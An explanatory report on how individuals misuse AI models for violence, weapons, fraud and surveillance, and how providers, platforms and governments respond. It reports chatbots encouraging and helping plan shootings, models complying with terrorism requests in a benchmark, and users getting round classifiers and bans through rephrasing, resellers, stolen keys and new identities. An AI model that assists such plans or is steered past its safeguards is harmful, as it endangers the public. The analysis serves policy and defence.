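According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds people back. They therefore don't treat a model's knowledge as proof that a novice could build a weapon, or assume that the other barriers will always be enough to stop one.

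Neither trial tested the much stronger models of late 2026. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a test in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, gives novices material uplift. The evidence is weak because the sample was very small, one unusual result had a large influence, and the test was designed to compare Beam with another AI model rather than with a search engine.

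### Attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot

Since the beginning of 2025, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America involving generative AI (*"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, counts more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. Its director, Adam Hadley, writes in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that these cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. Neither count shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

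The man who caused an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he already had experience in the use of force. OpenAI said ChatGPT had responded with information already available on the internet. If so, it probably saved him some time but gave him little he couldn't have found with a search engine.

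In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at his school after spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. A knife attack takes no technical knowledge. A search engine could have found him other people's manifestos, but it couldn't have edited his own or helped him work through his plan. ASIS International's account doesn't establish whether using the chatbot made him more determined.

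The Florida case has the most detailed public record of what a suspect asked. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the state's attorney general later opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the attorney general said the accused man had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* reports that the answers appear to have been factual. A search engine or a fellow student could have answered most of these questions.

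WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes court records in which the accused man told ChatGPT he felt worthless after a romantic rejection. ChatGPT tried to console him, which a search engine would not have done, and he then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. A friend who heard all this might have become alarmed and told someone. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026) reports that the widow of one of the people killed is suing OpenAI.

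There is more evidence of encouragement in the case of the 18-year-old who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026) describes a court filing covering more than a year of conversations, in which ChatGPT engaged with fantasies of mass violence. According to ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026), the chatbot also helped with planning.

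The family of a child badly wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting has sued OpenAI. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that the amended lawsuit alleges ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help and wrote elaborate shooting scenarios. A search engine might have supplied some of the practical information, but it could not have developed the same fantasy with one person for a year. But the filing presents one side of a legal dispute, and the conversations can't show what the shooter would have done without them. The shooter may also have sought them out because they were already planning violence.

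In all four attacks, the attackers or suspects could have found much of the practical information elsewhere. The Finnish and Canadian cases raise the separate concern that a chatbot is always available and may respond to a violent plan as it would to any other project. None of the four cases involved a weapon that only a specialist could make, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can replace laboratory skill.

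### A benchmark of terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how readily AI models help people who ask about terrorism. In a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, including two with their safeguards removed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. The testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal.

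To estimate what a competent person could find online, they had software run equivalent searches, then graded how much the model's answers added to the results. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search.

The models refused 57% of requests outright. They answered another 15% in full after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or planning with AI agents. Compliance with the same technical requests ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user stated.

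The two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley doesn't give the rates for the unaltered versions, so the effect of removing the safeguards is unclear.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave instructions that the testers judged accurate enough to act on. Hadley treats all the figures as lower bounds, because a real user could rephrase a request or keep asking. That is reasonable for measuring what models will write, but nobody tried to follow the answers, and in the biology trial most novices failed even though their models had no filters.

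Two more tests in 2026 found that refusals are unreliable. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys. Eight of ten chatbots helped them plan attacks in more than half of their responses. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes how federal investigators posing as ordinary users got similar help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

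Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and point out that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with most of this but thinks that a leading model without safeguards, run on private hardware, would be such a tool. Small models that fit on a home computer may fit that description, but the largest ones do not.

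### Does AI close the gap between intent and expertise?

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that AI is weakening one of the main limits on mass-casualty attacks. His essay appeared on the website of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network. He thinks extremists have been held back more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motivation. Manuals have always circulated, but extremists may be able to use an AI model to find out why an attempt failed, which they can't do with a manual.

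Klempner works for Alice, an AI safety services company. In February 2026, its staff posed as lone attackers and talked with several leading models. Specialists with doctorates then judged whether the answers were accurate and usable. One conversation ran to 54 pages and covered every stage of an attack. This is better evidence than a single answer, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with the information.

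Klempner also describes how would-be attackers give up. He suggests that about half of them drop out each time the effort required doubles. Under that rule, the number who finish is inversely proportional to the effort:

$$\frac{\text{number who finish with AI}}{\text{number who finish without AI}} = \frac{\text{effort without AI}}{\text{effort with AI}}$$

Suppose learning and planning make up 20% of the effort, and getting materials, practising and avoiding notice make up the rest. If AI removed all the learning and planning, the total effort would fall by 20%, and 25% more people would finish. If learning and planning made up 80% of the effort instead, five times as many would finish. Klempner's argument therefore depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Nobody can measure this well, because people who abandon a plot rarely tell anyone.

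Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and plenty of motivation, but it often failed because its members lacked tacit knowledge. An AI model might have diagnosed some of their mistakes. But much went wrong even though the cult had resources and helpers, and a lone novice has neither.

A chatbot may still make a lone attacker less likely to give up. Klempner cites a study of plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012 in which 52.9% of lone attackers were socially isolated. He thinks AI can act as their partner and mentor. This effect seems more plausible for simple attacks, where determination matters most, than for weapons that must be made in a laboratory.

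### Experts who used Claude

The weapons cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved people who already had much of what a novice lacks. The five biological cases involved working scientists who studied viruses, venoms or toxins. They used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and several hid who they were or what they were working on. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Such research can lead to a vaccine or a painkiller, but it can also produce knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

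The amount of help varied. Anthropic's filters limited one researcher to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with planning and data. In another case, a newer model took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters let most of the work on venoms and toxins through because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons. They can't reliably detect an expert's intent.

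Anthropic also described six cases involving conventional weapons. In four of them, people who already had the expertise and access to the hardware used Claude to develop software for weapons. A group in Yemen used it in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. As in the hacking cases, it is clearer that AI took the place of colleagues than that it made up for a lack of training.

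Armed groups can gain from AI in a similar way. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in West Africa. They were enthusiastic about AI. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI remained conventional. Such a group has experienced members who can test suggestions and discard bad ones.

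These cases show that AI is useful to people with training, equipment and colleagues. They don't show that it would give a lone novice the same abilities, since the scientists could judge Claude's suggestions and the weapons developers had something to test them on. They also don't show that novices are harmless. Anthropic searched a month of activity for biological research by users linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search wasn't designed to find someone working alone at home.

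## What companies, platforms and governments do in response

An attempt to do harm with AI usually passes through several organisations, each of which sees only part of it. For example, a scammer might use a hosted model to write a message, send it from a fake social media profile, phone whoever replies and ask for a bank transfer. The model's provider sees the message but not the victim. The social media platform sees the profile and the messages. The phone company knows a call took place but not what the caller said, and the bank sees a customer paying someone new. The police learn about the fraud only if someone reports it, usually after the money has gone.

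### What a model provider can see

Besides training a model to refuse, a provider can run classifiers, separate programs that check for misuse and can stop the model from responding. The Hacker News (2026) describes one that Anthropic designed to stop a model from helping users plan cyberattacks, turn software flaws into working attacks or avoid security software. Investigators can also look into suspicious accounts, ban them and pass their findings to the authorities or other companies.

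Some of Anthropic's cases begin with an outside tip. It first identified the pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The operator had been producing material every day, so Anthropic had apparently missed it in its own monitoring or not given it priority.

The safeguards were inconsistent too. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but did worse when the purpose was harder to see in any one request. It refused to write a surveillance report for a user linked to Chinese police work, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

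Companies often ban an account after its user has already done much of the work with the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the agency runs the finished system on its own computers with local models, so the ban didn't stop it. A lone offender can likewise keep any program or text a model produced before the ban.

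Bans have interrupted some operations, but the published cases can't show what share of misuse providers catch.

### Stolen keys, resellers and new identities

Banning an account works best when it belongs to the person misusing it. With a stolen access key, a thief can use someone else's account or sell the key. Members of one extortion group in Anthropic's report used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

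Some people also use AI models through resellers rather than directly from providers. One account that Anthropic investigated was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning such an account cuts off all its customers, but they can look for another reseller. Buyers also take risks. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, supplied a different model, and stole its customers' login details.

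A ban may achieve little against a determined business, as a case from May 2026 shows. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the requests to a platform serving dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using new identities. The platform also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

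The classifier worked in that case, blocking every exchange about the application. But one company's refusal offers little protection if people can get the help from another company's model. A lone novice would struggle to build such a platform but might be able to buy access to one.

Access to the most closely guarded models seems harder to steal. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

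### Access for verified users

Classifiers have particular trouble with requests from experts, which may look the same whether the expert is developing a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes. In these programmes, the provider checks who users are and where they work, then gives them help that it withholds from the public. This lets the provider keep strict filters for everyone else without blocking legitimate users such as vaccine laboratories.

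This reduces users' privacy. Anthropic says the provider needs information about users' accounts and institutions and must keep some data about what they do. A scientist may not want a company to hold records of an unpublished discovery. Some business customers pay for services that keep no such records. The platform in the virus case used one, which hid the content of its users' requests.

Verification also shuts some people out, because a self-employed security researcher or a student in a country the company doesn't serve will find it much harder than a university laboratory to prove what they do. Governments may exclude people for their own reasons. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, an American government order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic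 suspended access to both models, one of which it had launched three days earlier.

Users may not know that a restriction applies to them, and so can't ask for an exception. That same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading some requests made to its most capable model.

Identity checks don't show what users intend, since the users in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists. The checks also give thieves a reason to target trusted users, and Anthropic reports that some groups have already tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

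### Delaying a release

A provider can withhold a model if the filters aren't good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) until its misuse classifiers improved. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

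Anthropic gives up sales by waiting, which makes the admission more credible. But the pause covers only new models and doesn't bind other companies. OpenAI had made a similar choice that summer. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Model hosts and social platforms

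Companies that host open-weight models online can see who uploads a model and how the uploader describes it, but not what people do with it after downloading it. Because Hugging Face has left most altered models online, there is little evidence of what determined enforcement would achieve.

Social platforms see far more of what their users do. They can look for accounts that behave alike and recognise forbidden pictures by checking them against a list of digital fingerprints called hashes. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains that hashes have worked against images of child sexual abuse because a few hundred thousand known images circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image does not have a hash on the list.

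The number of new images matters too. In 2023, the American clearinghouse for such reports received a million in one day because of a single viral meme. It coped only because software could group the copies. If a million people each generated a different image, grouping would help much less.

Kelley and colleagues studied how AI affects people who do this work. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they held five six-hour workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. Participants came from companies, universities and civil society, and some had law enforcement experience.

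Experts in all five fields thought AI helped both attackers and defenders. They expected attackers to gain first, because AI lets people produce harmful material faster and with less skill. One scam specialist expected people who had never committed fraud to try it because it had become so easy. A child-safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed about the same.

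The experts hoped AI would later help defenders find harmful material, investigate networks, answer propaganda and support victims. They also hoped it could make moderators' work less distressing. But the researchers had asked them to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm two years in the future, which probably encouraged these hopes. The discussion of attackers came with no instruction to be optimistic or pessimistic.

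The study reports informed opinions and doesn't measure how many new offenders there are or how well any defence works. Each field had only one group of eight to ten people. The workshops took place at Google offices, and four of the five researchers worked for Google. The last workshop was held before AI agents became widely used, so the participants may have underestimated both attackers and defenders.

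### Banks, telephone companies and the police

Without knowing whether AI wrote a message, a bank can delay an unusual payment, ask the customer about it, or close an account that receives money from many strangers. The retired doctor in the phishing trial had nearly lost their savings to an earlier scammer, but a bank declined the payment.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment within the country. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so the receiving bank also has a financial reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency or payments abroad, which leaves out much of the money lost to romance-baiting. Refunding victims doesn't prove that the rule reduces the number of attempted scams.

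Telephone companies can block suspicious numbers and trace who placed a large batch of calls. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary election. Tracing worked, but only after the calls had gone out. The American communications regulator fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant who admitted arranging the calls, $6 million, and the company that had carried them agreed to pay $1 million. The regulator also ruled that the existing law on automated calls covers AI voices. A jury later acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges.

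Police, unlike companies, can search homes, seize computers and make arrests. But they usually need a report first, and companies have to decide when to make one. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said it had detected and banned the attacker's account in June 2025, about eight months earlier. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided the conversations didn't show an imminent and credible threat.

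That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Many people write violent fiction or describe frightening thoughts without planning to hurt anyone. A lower threshold would bring more of them to police attention and might discourage some from talking about their thoughts at all. However, banning the attacker's account didn't give anyone who knew the attacker a chance to intervene.

### Software makers and the limited window

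Software makers can fix the weaknesses that hackers rely on, which protects their customers whichever model an attacker uses. But customers need to install the fixes quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed it. The Hacker News reports that one of Anthropic's strongest models could turn some newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours or even minutes, which previously took weeks. A company that installs updates once a month is therefore exposed for most of that month.

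The same models can help defenders. *Project Glasswing* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies joined Anthropic in a partnership against AI-driven hacking in April 2026. On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

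OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-assisted attacks will become much more common and sophisticated within months. It recommends that every organisation fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work, and that security companies continuously test defences against the strongest AI models. It also recommends that governments pay for protection at essential services that lack staff or money, such as hospitals and water companies, and that AI companies give these services access to models, funding and practical help.

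These requests are sensible, and they allow for the fact that many organisations can't switch off an old system to repair it. But the letter contains no deadlines or specific funding commitments, and several signatories sell the AI tools it recommends. Its success will depend on how many weaknesses organisations repair.

### Slowing the spread or preparing for it

Filters, verification and delayed releases are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that this approach can't work indefinitely. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so more people can build one. Stopping all of them would require increasingly intrusive controls.

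A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models. Toner calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use that time to prepare. On this view, a restriction can be valuable even if it is certain to fail eventually.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, describes how societies might prepare. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability at a given level of spread. A society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. With a scam, for example, the threat of prison may prevent the attempt, a delayed payment may stop the loss, and a refund may repair it. The paper treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI development and release, which become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows and which block good uses along with bad ones.

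Withholding a model can give defenders only a short time to prepare. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 because of fears about fake news, then released it in November. By then, The Decoder reports, alternatives existed and the feared harms had not appeared. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept models of that class from the public, partly because of their hacking abilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic released a version in June. Open-weight models lag the best hosted ones by a few months, which may be long enough to repair a program, but a hospital can need years to replace its old equipment.

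Companies can shorten the buffer by training their own models on a rival's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. It also found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about dangerous subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and benefits from stricter rules against copying, so independent evidence would be useful.

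The argument for restricting AI tools is strongest where defences take a long time to prepare and a single failure could be catastrophic, as with biological weapons. A few extra months is too short for a country to build a new vaccine industry, but it may be long enough to improve checks on suppliers. Restriction can no longer delay the use of AI for fraudulent letters and false news, so the remaining responses include stopping payments and finding false accounts.

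The two strategies, restriction and preparation, compete when restriction becomes burdensome. Toner is concerned partly about freedom, because a government would have to watch a great many people to keep a cheap, widely understood technology from everyone. Supporters of restriction can reply that preparation has often been slow even when the danger was obvious. For example, many of the weaknesses that AI-assisted hackers now use had been known for years.

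### What the law covers

Most laws on individual misuse concern the act rather than the tool, so fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are crimes in most countries whether or not AI was used. Some newer laws cover harms that AI has made easier to cause. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws deter people who expect to be caught, but they may do little about an anonymous offender in another country.

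The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer AI models in Europe, wherever those companies are based. It entered into force in August 2024, but lawmakers have delayed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the act gives relatively little attention to malicious use of agents. The code of practice for general-purpose models requires much more against misuse, but companies can choose whether to sign it.

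The EU's AI Act doesn't ban open-weight models. It excuses their developers from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that powerful must assess and reduce the risk whether or not they publish the weights. People who later modify a model usually don't take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, they generally count as the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

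Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law doesn't forbid them to release weights. Federal testing before release is voluntary. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to make testing mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mandatory tests could stop a dangerous model before its weights became public.

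## What changes for society when many more people can do harm

Filters, laws and policing are easier to manage when few people are dangerous. In the past, few people had both the motive and the ability to cause a disaster. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people with more ability may even tend to have less motive. Someone able to start an epidemic would probably have a doctorate, discipline and a promising career, and so a lot to lose. He fears that AI will break this link by giving an expert's ability to people who have the motive but lack the discipline.

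When few people were both willing and able to do harm, societies could deter most offenders, investigate the few skilled ones and otherwise trust strangers. If AI tools give more people the ability to do harm, the threat of prison will still deter those who fear it, but more of the people who don't fear it will have the means to act.

Crimes become harder to investigate when more people are able to commit them, because police can no longer work through a short list of suspects. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the skill and facilities to misuse the genome of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many if companies are included. The other estimated 40 to 70. Detectives could interview 70 people in a few weeks, but not 30,000, and the list would be even longer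 if AI removed the need for expertise.

Trust in everyday communication has already weakened. A familiar voice or a well-written letter used to be fairly good evidence of who it came from, because most people couldn't fake one.

Giving more people the ability to do harm doesn't necessarily lead to more disasters. The specialists Olvera interviewed think attackers nearly always prefer bombs, guns or cyberattacks to biological weapons, which are slow and hard to aim. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001. AI makes the simpler attacks easier too, so it may not change this preference. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that a disturbed person may not have the patience for months of work, even with an AI guide. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But some terrorists are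 patient, and he thinks the risk of a major attack becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Suppose $N$ people are able to cause a disaster, and each has a chance $p$ of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table uses an invented value of $p$, 1 in 10,000.

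| People able to cause a disaster | Average number of disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The chance of a disaster grows with time as it does with the number of people. A thousand people have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in ten years, the same as ten thousand people in one year.

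Nobody knows the true value of $p$, and it surely differs between people. If Amodei is right, newcomers are more dangerous than the experts who could already act. For example, if $p$ is one in a million per year for each of 1,000 experts, the total yearly risk is 0.1%. If 10,000 newcomers with a $p$ of one in 100,000 gain the same ability, the total rises to 9.6%. The risk grows about 96-fold, while the number of able people grows 11-fold. But if most newcomers give up, as the objection to Amodei's argument suggests, the risk might barely change.

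Attempts to cause harm are probably not independent of one another either. One attack may inspire imitators, and a new AI model may give thousands of people the same ability in the same week. A single fix may also stop all of them. If attempts tend to succeed or fail together, there can be more years without a disaster and a few years with several, even if the average number stays the same.

The formula is useful for rare disasters so severe that even one is too many. It is useless for scams, because the chance of at least one scam this year is already 100%. For scams and other frequent, smaller harms, the total harm is what matters. If the number of scammers doubles and each steals as much as before, losses double even though the chance of at least one scam stays the same.

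*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the survival of whole civilisations. In its model, a civilisation's expected lifespan is less than 1 divided by the product of two parameters, one for how lethal its biotechnology is and one for its psychology and society. With the biotechnology parameter based on a database of medical research, the model predicts a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. But the prediction is little more than a worked example, because there is no good way to measure how many people would end civilisation if they could.

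### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society could do if very many people became able to do harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

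Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which need material that is very hard to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way for anyone to make a bomb from everyday objects. Governments could have banned the research, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. They could have confiscated the objects, but people would have hidden some. No single person could have destroyed civilisation, but he thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

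Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

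Some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment can't deter them, and changing people's minds wouldn't help much unless it reached nearly all of them. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause devastation with a future technology. If the number required could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, Bostrom estimates that halving the group would cut the risk by only 5% to 10%, because that is the chance that halving would bring the group below the number required.

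Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing could protect the world against every technology of this kind. He describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers check anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Governments might have only days to react to a dangerous discovery, so they would have to build the system in advance, though they could leave it mostly unused until such a discovery was made.

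He doesn't recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh its dangers, such as helping despots suppress rebellion. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects to the urn metaphor because it suggests that anyone who keeps drawing must eventually get a black ball. Bostrom doesn't claim this, and he accepts that a later invention can remove a danger that an earlier one created. But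 the image does make disaster seem more certain than his argument supports.

False alarms are another problem. If the system caught all 8,000 dangerous people but also wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after losing several cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter, but this system would flag ten times that many. Constant surveillance could also create new grievances and so increase the number of dangerous people.

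Most of the harms that AI makes easier today are far below Bostrom's threshold. Fake news sites and romance scams, however numerous, are not comparable to the loss of hundreds of cities, so his argument doesn't justify total surveillance to prevent them. It applies mainly to biological weapons, an area where novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from AI.

### When more effort helps defenders

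Bostrom's argument matters most where defence can't keep up with attack. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent or absorb attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that this balance can change when both sides scale up what they are already doing, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

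One of their examples is the search for software flaws. A program has $V$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and repairs $D$, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

$$A \times \frac{V-D}{V}$$

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides always find equally many, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
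|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort by both sides to find flaws helps the attacker, because they mostly find different ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, more effort helps the defender, because few flaws are left unrepaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, in which an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front. They expected AI to increase the number of flaws that both sides find, which would plausibly favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. AI could help defenders sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

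The pattern holds only if defenders can cover every weak point, covering one stops the attack there, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. These conditions aren't always met. For missile attacks on a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that growth would probably keep favouring the attacker, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of missiles. They left phishing, pathogens and terrorism to later work. The pattern seems unlikely to hold for scams, since defenders can't identify and guard against every moment when a person is lonely or in a hurry.

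Their model has one attacker, so it doesn't cover what happens when many people can search. Suppose the defender has repaired 90 of the 100 flaws, and 100 attackers each find 5 of the 100 at random. Each remaining flaw then has a 99.4% chance of being found by at least one attacker. Many poor searchers can therefore find almost everything the defender missed. They would find much less if they all used the same AI model and it kept leading them to the same flaws.

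Defenders also have to make the effort to find flaws. If attackers find all 100 flaws while the defender still finds only 10, attackers can use the other 90. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations outside the technology industry. Leading technology companies will probably invest in defence, but a small firm or a local authority may not.

There is some evidence that AI can do the defender's work. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. That is past the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and 39% remained open. According to the update, the overall effect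 on the balance between attack and defence is unclear. Tools have since improved for both sides, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that a program that tests a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. Giving defenders such a tool first could therefore matter more than making a purely defensive one.

The outlook is worse in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Amodei expects little from defence because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly.

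### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker tries to use its output.

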